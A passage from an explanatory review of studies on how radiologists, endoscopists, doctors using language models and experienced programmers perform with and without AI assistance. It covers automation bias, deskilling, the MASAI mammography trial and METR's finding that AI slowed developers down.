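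*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a newer analysis, qualifies this. It used all 227 radiologists and also considered how well each one's confidence matched their accuracy. Counting yes-or-no answers on the 15 findings, average accuracy rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others whose confidence was equally well matched, and radiologists with better-matched confidence gained more than others who were equally accurate.

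These differences were about as large as the average gain, at roughly 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points for a typical difference between radiologists. It makes sense that someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to rely on the AI. But Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and neither link was statistically reliable in a subset of 140 radiologists, so these results are not yet a sound basis for a hospital to choose who gets the software.

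### Prostate and brain scans

A diagnosis can match a panel's and still be wrong, but for prostate cancer, doctors can check it with a biopsy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight practising radiologists to read 75 prostate MRI scans with known biopsy results, 23 of which showed clinically significant cancer. The radiologists first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's yes-or-no answer, with an outline around any suspicious area, and made a final decision.

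Radiologists were right on 63.2% of scans alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right on 69.3%. The improvement over unaided reading was statistically significant, but the gap between assisted radiologists and the AI was not. Radiologists and the AI disagreed on about 30% of scans, and the radiologists changed their answer in only a fifth of those disagreements. When they kept their own answer, they were right 44% of the time and the AI was right 56% of the time. Because of this underreliance, they missed most of the improvement the AI could have given them.

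At least 30 days later, the researchers told each radiologist how accurate they had been alone and with the AI, and how accurate the AI was by itself. The radiologists then read 100 scans, half of them repeated from the first round, with the AI's answer visible from the start. They followed the AI slightly more often but were still less accurate than it was, this time by a statistically significant margin. On the 50 repeated scans, their accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% in the first round. Being told that the AI was better than them was apparently not enough for them to match its accuracy, although the study can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing the AI's answer first.

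*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports a similar ordering for 11 radiologists, but with a wider gap between the assisted radiologists and the AI. Eight improved with the AI's help, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse.

| Task | Unaided expert | Assisted expert | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, first round | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
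| Prostate MRI, second round | Not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| Brain tumours (balanced accuracy) | 69.8% | 74.3% | 82.4% |

The specialists in these studies performed better with the AI than without it, unlike the average radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment. They did not outperform the AI alone, so the studies found augmentation without complementarity.

Both studies also found combinations that beat the AI. In the brain tumour study, the model scored 84.1% when it received the radiologists' input, slightly more than the 82.4% it scored alone. The radiologists had useful information, but the model was better than they were at combining it with its own predictions. In the first round of the prostate study, a majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists was right on 73.3% of scans, only three more scans than the AI. In the second round, the vote was right on one fewer scan than the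 AI. Few hospitals could spare eight radiologists for each scan anyway.

### Would it be different in a hospital?

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment knew that no patient's treatment depended on their readings, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Agarwal and colleagues reply that many radiologists already work remotely on similar screens, and that participants were as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. The researchers also offered some participants a $120 bonus linked to accuracy, which made no significant difference to their performance or to the AI's effect on it. These are good reasons to think the participants were trying, but they don't show how radiologists would treat the AI's advice if they could be sued for ignoring it.

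Another objection is that the radiologists were new to this AI. Before starting, they saw its predictions on 50 example X-rays, read about its accuracy and had to pass a short test on how it worked. The radiologists in Vietnam used it in four sessions over at least six weeks, and its effect on their accuracy didn't noticeably change. But the study didn't test feedback or longer experience, and without feedback a radiologist has little chance to learn when the AI is wrong.

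Radiologists do change how they use an AI over longer periods. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an approved AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, they at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change. The radiologists might have learned that the AI was usually right, or they might have stopped checking so carefully. The rejection rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure agreement with the AI, not accuracy.

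CheXpert also dates from 2019, and newer models may be better. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as similar to the commercial products that followed, and they leave open whether their results apply to generative AI. Yu and colleagues found that the AI's errors were linked to the harm to radiologists' performance, which suggests that a more accurate model would mislead them less often. They also point out that CheXpert gave only probabilities, and that an AI that marked the location of a suspected problem might be easier to use well. The AI in the prostate study did outline suspicious areas, and radiologists still rejected most of its corrections. If radiologists give a better model as little weight as they gave these, their accuracy will improve by less than the model's.

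## Breast screening and colonoscopy: wrong prompts, redesigned work and lost skill

Radiologists in Swedish breast screening find about one cancer per 200 women screened. Because they look for a single disease, the scans are easier to sort by risk than chest X-rays. The work is also repetitive, so radiologists may start to rely on software that is usually right. Researchers have tested what happens when the software gives a radiologist a wrong rating, and when it is used to decide how many radiologists read each scan. In colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel with a camera, researchers have also measured how well doctors work without AI after some months of using it.

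### Planted errors in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what looked like a new AI system. The system was fake, and the researchers had set its ratings in advance using BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

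| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the rating was correct. Experience made a clear difference only when the rating was wrong. In those cases, even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of the mammograms right.

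The fall from 80% to 20% combines the benefit of correct ratings with the harm of wrong ones, because both figures come from assisted radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues compared readings with right advice to readings with wrong advice, not to readings by unaided radiologists or by an AI alone. An inexperienced radiologist with no rating might have got 70% of these mammograms right, or 50%, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall is impairment.

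A smaller experiment on brain scans does include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the mark and 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. These percentages are rough, with only 30 readings per group, but they do show that false marks impaired the inexperienced readers.

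Planting errors is a sensible way to test how radiologists respond to wrong advice. If only one rating in 100 had been wrong, most of the radiologists in the mammography experiment would have finished without seeing an error. But an AI's average effect depends on how often it is wrong, and the researchers chose the error rate in this experiment.

At the accuracies in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would be right on 62% of mammograms if 30% of the AI's ratings were wrong, and on 77% if 5% were wrong. A very experienced one would be right on 71% and 80%, and the AI alone on 70% and 95%. The radiologists behave the same way in both cases, but most of their errors come from accepting bad advice when 30% of the ratings are wrong, and from rejecting good advice when 5% are wrong.

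Radiologists might behave differently in ordinary use. When every third or fourth mammogram has a wrong rating, they have some chance of noticing that the system is poor. After months of correct ratings, they have less reason to look hard, so each rare error might do more damage. A real program may also make mistakes on different scans from the ones the researchers picked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the experiment's internal validity strong but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

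In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including showing how confident the AI is in each rating. That may not be enough, since the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities and still drew the wrong conclusions from them.

### Letting AI decide how many radiologists read a scan

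European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reading finds only about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to an analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. It also takes a lot of time, and radiologists are in short supply. Lång's team ran the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden to test whether an AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

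Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their scans. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI called Transpara first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read.

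The AI also advised the radiologists, who could see its risk score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, they could switch on marks around suspicious areas, but they were told to read the scan without the marks first. They were also told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

The screening results in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The later count of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

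| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening by one or two radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than screening by two unaided radiologists, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is augmentation of the whole screening process rather than of an individual radiologist.

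The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because these include cancers that screening missed and are often aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so AI-supported screening met their standard. The trial showed only that it was not much worse on this measure. Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers is true of the count, but the trial did not establish that AI reduced them.

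Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. So, chance aside, most of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening round, or would never have caused any trouble. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. That is encouraging, but results from later screening rounds are needed to tell whether finding these cancers sooner leads to fewer advanced cancers.

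### Why the Swedish approach worked

An AI can help sort scans even if radiologists are bad at combining its assessment with their own. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. About 7% of the scans in the trial scored 10. If those scans contained 88% of the cancers found, about one in 13 of them showed a cancer, compared with one in 1,200 of the rest. A second reader is far more likely to be useful for the scans that scored 10.

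Mistakes also do less harm under this arrangement. When the AI wrongly gives a scan a low score, the woman loses a second reading, but a radiologist still looks at her scan. Radiologists don't have to decide whether a score of 6 warrants asking a colleague, because the rule determines which scans get a second reading.

However, removing second readings can't by itself find more cancers. Sorting explains the saved work, but the 76 extra cancers must have come mostly from something else, presumably the scores and the marks. Hernström and colleagues say they showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that a scan is high-risk should look harder and be more willing to call the woman back, and one who knows it is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms. The mammography experiment exploited the same tendency with planted errors, but MASAI's scores were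 usually informative. MASAI used both routing and advice, so it isn't clean evidence that routing succeeds where advice fails.

The radiologists often overruled the AI. They recalled only 39% of the women in its highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled 1,110 women in total, while the AI gave 3,800 scans a score of 10, so recalling everyone with that score would have more than tripled the number.

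Radiologists using AI may miss more of the cancers that it tends to score too low. Invasive lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and radiologists found 31 of them in the AI group and 40 in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no sign of lower scores for this type. But a rise in the total number of cancers found could hide a drop in one type.

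Radiologists may also have improved with practice. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported screening found 244 cancers, 20% more than the 203 found by standard screening. Among the remaining women, by subtraction, the two methods found about 94 and 59. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and came to trust it as they learned the outcomes of the women they had recalled. However, the later numbers are small, so the change could be due to chance.

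### What the trial did not compare

MASAI had no AI-alone group, and the researchers never ran the AI on the control group's scans, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgment or made it worse. It also had no group in which a single radiologist read without AI, and none in which the AI sorted the scans but radiologists saw neither scores nor marks. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of single reading, AI sorting, and the scores and marks.

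Another Swedish study, by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues, came closer to testing AI alone. It found that AI by itself performed about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in the study read the scans without seeing the AI's results. Scans with high AI scores went to a meeting where radiologists discussed them. So "AI alone" meant that the AI replaced the first readers, but people could still overrule it before a woman was called back.

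A better AI would probably improve the sorting. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which show up between screenings, the share hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. On these figures, upgrading would make it safer to drop second readings but wouldn't flag more interval cancers.

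### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems analyze the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

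Four Polish centres began using such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the examinations done without AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

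Both rates describe unaided experts, so this differs from the impairment that false marks caused in the brain scan experiment. *Deskilling* is a loss of unaided ability after a period of working with AI. A doctor's assisted results can look good while it happens. The harm appears when the software is down or she moves to a clinic without it. It can also appear while the AI is running, if the AI misses a growth and she has to notice it herself.

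The fall in Poland may have had other causes. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI over those months, and the software was not the only change. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took.

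Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also advised caution about blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

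Even if the AI was responsible, "lost skill" may be the wrong description. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. Attention could recover much faster than a forgotten skill, perhaps after a few weeks without the software. It is also unclear how much patients were harmed, since the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was practically the same in both periods.

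### Follow-up studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

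| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. It made no reliable difference to the experienced ones, and neither group did reliably worse after losing it than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the results were compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise, so a modest loss is possible. The trial also excluded growths under 5 mm, so if the Polish doctors were mainly missing small ones, the Norwegian measure might not detect the same problem.

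The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues point to this difference and suggest that the harm might fade once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors alternated between working with and without it, as in Poland. Over three years, their detection rate without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

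The Japanese data also started an argument about whether AI impairs doctors while they use it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI. They suggested that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each.

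The team replies that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would be unlikely to miss them with or without AI. The team also says the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study hadn't measured, which seems the more likely explanation because patients weren't randomly assigned. The difference in high-grade adenomas was also small (79 versus 72). Ruling out the distraction that Henry and East describe would require a randomised trial large enough to compare the number of cancers found.

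The Polish result is a reason to look for deskilling among experienced doctors, but later studies have not confirmed it. Deskilling, if it occurs, would also distort comparisons between work with and without AI. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the last two rates would suggest augmentation, even though both are lower than the first. Budzyń and colleagues argue that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials of colonoscopy AI may come from doctors doing worse than usual in the examinations without it. The same could be true of MASAI, where the radiologists in the control group were also using AI in other sessions. A hospital can check for this only if it measures its doctors' unaided performance before it installs the software.

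## Doctors diagnosing with language models

The imaging software in the last two sections gave doctors a probability, a score or a mark on an image. A language model can read a patient's whole history, suggest several diagnoses and answer questions about them, so a doctor who uses one has to choose what to ask it as well as judge its output.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this with 50 American doctors, who each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual resources, such as Google. The other half had only the usual resources, so "unaided" here means without AI.

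For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Access to GPT-4 could plausibly have lowered doctors' scores by as much as 4 points or raised them by as much as 8, so the trial didn't establish whether it helped or hurt. Doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as those without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored much higher.

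### Why a stronger diagnostician barely helped

All 22 doctors whose chat logs survived consulted GPT-4, but nobody had trained them to use it, and nine of the 25 in the group had used it at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts might have made it more helpful.

Chat logs from a similar trial show how much doctors' questions can vary. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, doctors consulted ChatGPT about a patient with chest pain. Many pasted in the whole case, but others asked narrower questions, such as which treatments improve outcomes for a certain kind of heart attack. A doctor who asks only that will learn about treatment, but not that the model would have suggested a different diagnosis if given the full case.

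Doctors may also keep a wrong diagnosis after seeing the right one. Goh's trial didn't test this, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, but a later trial did. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, had doctors diagnose difficult kidney cases, then showed them suggestions prepared in advance with GPT-5, so nobody had to write a prompt. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, so these doctors made far more errors from underreliance than from overreliance.

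GPT-4 scored its 92% with a prompt that Goh and colleagues had refined over several rounds, following published advice, while the doctors typed whatever came to mind. But the score doesn't seem to depend on that particular prompt. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues later used the same cases with a different, also carefully written prompt, and GPT-4 alone had a median score of 89.5%.

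The marking scheme may have favoured the model more than the prompt did. Of the 19 points, 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against them, and only four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A model can fill in every box in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may know the answer and not bother to write down the evidence against the alternatives. Part of the gap could therefore come from the model writing more complete answers. On the final diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of doing better, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

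### A new interface, trained doctors and a newer model

Everett and colleagues tried to fix how doctors and GPT-4 worked together. They recruited 70 doctors and instructed the model to analyse each case separately from the doctor. The model then produced a table showing where the two agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

Doctors who saw the model's analysis before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. Some of the second group's gain may have come from reconsidering the case, but the first group did at least as well without a second attempt. On the final diagnosis and next steps, 36% of the second group's answers improved and 8% got worse.

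This is augmentation, and it brought the doctors' scores close to those of the AI alone. The paper gives the AI's average score as 87% and 90% in different places. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but with only 30 answers from the AI alone, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over Goh's trial to the new design. That is plausible, but no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Their doctors also took part a year later and had more experience with such tools. By their count, 8% were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

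The design was flawed when the doctor went first, because the doctor's answer influenced the model's list even though the model was instructed to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, the list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received the doctor's answer, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who saw the model agree could therefore mistake their own influence for independent support.

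Training the doctors first is another possible remedy. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 58 doctors were trained in AI and then worked through up to six cases. Those who used a language model averaged 71.4%, and those who didn't averaged 42.6%. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the assisted doctors. Both groups were trained, so the trial can't show what the training added. The unaided doctors also scored far lower than the American doctors had, so the model had more room to improve their scores.

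The kidney trial used a much newer model, GPT-5, and 75% of its 97 participants were kidney specialists. Participants' three suggested diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. Before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, the doctors in the GPT-5 group scored only 25.4%, perhaps because they put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. The 20-point difference between the two groups is therefore a safer estimate of GPT-5's benefit than the 32-point gain over those first answers.

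| Trial | Unaided expert | Assisted expert | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| American doctors, redesigned GPT-4, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| American doctors, redesigned GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Doctors in Pakistan, after training | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The kidney figures count correct diagnoses and the others are marks for reasoning, so figures are comparable only within a row. The redesigned interface came closest to closing the gap between assisted doctors and AI alone. A newer model didn't close it, and assisted doctors didn't outperform AI alone in any of these trials.

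*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a language model were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone. This is complementarity among novices, but it at least shows that people can improve on a language model's diagnoses, even without much medical experience.

### Certified software that saved time

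Prof. Valmed is a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 doctors from Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three published cases of rheumatic disease. Half used Prof. Valmed, and the rest used conventional resources. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that doctors using Prof. Valmed put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the other group. Doctors using the software took 94 seconds per case, and the others took 206.

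Both groups gave a first answer before consulting anything. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the AI group scored 22.2% on these answers and the search group 23.3%. AI then helped doctors improve on their first answers, but only by about as much as an ordinary search did. Without the search group, a study could have reported the same result as a success for AI.

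The AI alone was also right in 33.3% of cases. Here the assisted doctors matched it, but only because it was no better than a doctor with a search engine. Saving nearly two minutes per case is still a benefit if accuracy holds up, but three cases are too few to show that it does.

The researchers found signs of substantial overreliance and little underreliance, the reverse of the kidney trial. As with the mammograms, the AIs' error rates may explain much of the difference between the trials, since GPT-5 was usually right and Prof. Valmed's first choice was wrong two times in three. The assisted doctors' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Doctors in the other group were also overconfident, so the software was not the only cause of overconfidence.

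### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors in these trials never saw how their patients did afterwards. In practice, a doctor might discover that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to her patients.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. Participants imagined treating 60 patients for an invented disease. Labels, supposedly from an AI, marked half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. Participants chose whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

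The first experiment had 105 doctors. Whether patients were labelled "high" or "low", 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors gave it to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At those rates, about five fewer of the 30 "low" patients would recover than if they had received the drug as often as the "high" patients. The doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 was correct.

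In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still gave it to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for "high" patients and 47 for "low" ones, when the correct answer was zero for both.

The doctors' own choices probably helped hide the error. At the rates in the first experiment, a doctor treats about 27 "high" patients and sees 19 recover, with only three untreated patients for comparison. She treats about 17 "low" patients and sees 12 recover. The recovery rate is the same, but the "high" group gives her more successes to remember. Doctors who treated more "low" patients also rated the drug higher for those patients, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

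Neither experiment had a group without labels or one in which the AI decided alone, so they show overreliance but can't measure impairment. Doctors might well have overrated the useless drug without AI, since they rated it 47 even for patients who supposedly wouldn't respond. The 20-point difference in ratings between the two labels is the clearest sign of the AI's influence.

It was somewhat reasonable for the doctors to follow the labels, since they knew nothing about the invented disease and nobody told them whether anyone had tested the AI. With a real disease, they could compare the AI's answers with their own knowledge. But they would also have to wait longer for outcomes, and few real patients fall into such neat groups.

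### Written cases and real patients

Some of the largest reported gaps between AI and doctors come from tests in which the two worked separately. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. That was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced doctors, which implies that the doctors were right on 21% or less.

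These scores compare the AI alone with unaided doctors, so they don't measure how well doctors would do using the AI.

The main objection to the trials of doctors with language models is that they use published case records instead of patients. A clinician has to talk to the patient, examine them and pick out what matters before a case can be written, so an AI's score on written cases depends partly on that clinician's work. AFTAU's *AI diagnoses slightly more accurate than those of human physicians*, about a Tel Aviv University study of virtual visits, gives the example of a COVID-19 patient who reports shortness of breath. A doctor may recognise this as mild congestion, while an AI that has only the patient's answers might send them to an emergency room.

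The objection may explain why the assisted doctors had so little to add, but not why they did worse than the AI, since both had the same written case. To do better than the AI, a doctor has to know or notice something the AI doesn't, and a written case leaves out most of what she would learn by seeing the patient. Assisted doctors might therefore compare better with the AI in a clinic than on paper.

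Judging care from written records can make AI assistance look more useful than it is. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Nigeria. The workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who later reviewed some of the notes preferred the assisted plans, but doctors at the clinics, who had examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Neither group knew which plans were written with AI help.

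A larger trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had a language model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare in both groups that even a trial this large could have missed a modest benefit.

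## Experienced programmers working with AI tools

Most of the doctors in the language-model trials diagnosed written cases rather than patients in person. Programmers are easier to study on their real work, because they can time each task and still finish it to the standard their project requires. In the best-known study of this kind, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. When the researchers tried to repeat the measurement a few months later, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

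### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years.

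Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could still choose not to use it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the code.

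Earlier studies often counted lines of code or finished tasks. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, since it may write longer code or lead people to split work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having developers define their tasks before random assignment.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted difference in average times was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

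The trial compared experts working with and without AI, and they were slower with it. The quality of the code was about the same. The trial didn't time the AI alone, but Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but leave out tests or documentation that the projects required. For this work, the AI of early 2025 was probably below both crossovers, since it slowed the experts down and couldn't have replaced them.

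### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6, both with AI and without it. They were wrong about how AI affected their speed, which is harder to learn from experience because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who finishes in two hours with AI never finds out that she would have needed only 100 minutes without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for working faster.

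This helps explain why developers kept using an optional AI tool that slowed them down. If they had known about the slowdown, they would presumably have stopped using the tool.

People still report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

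Such answers may be more accurate than they were in 2025, because the tools are better. But the survey had no group working without AI, so it can't measure how much more accurate they are.

### Where the time went

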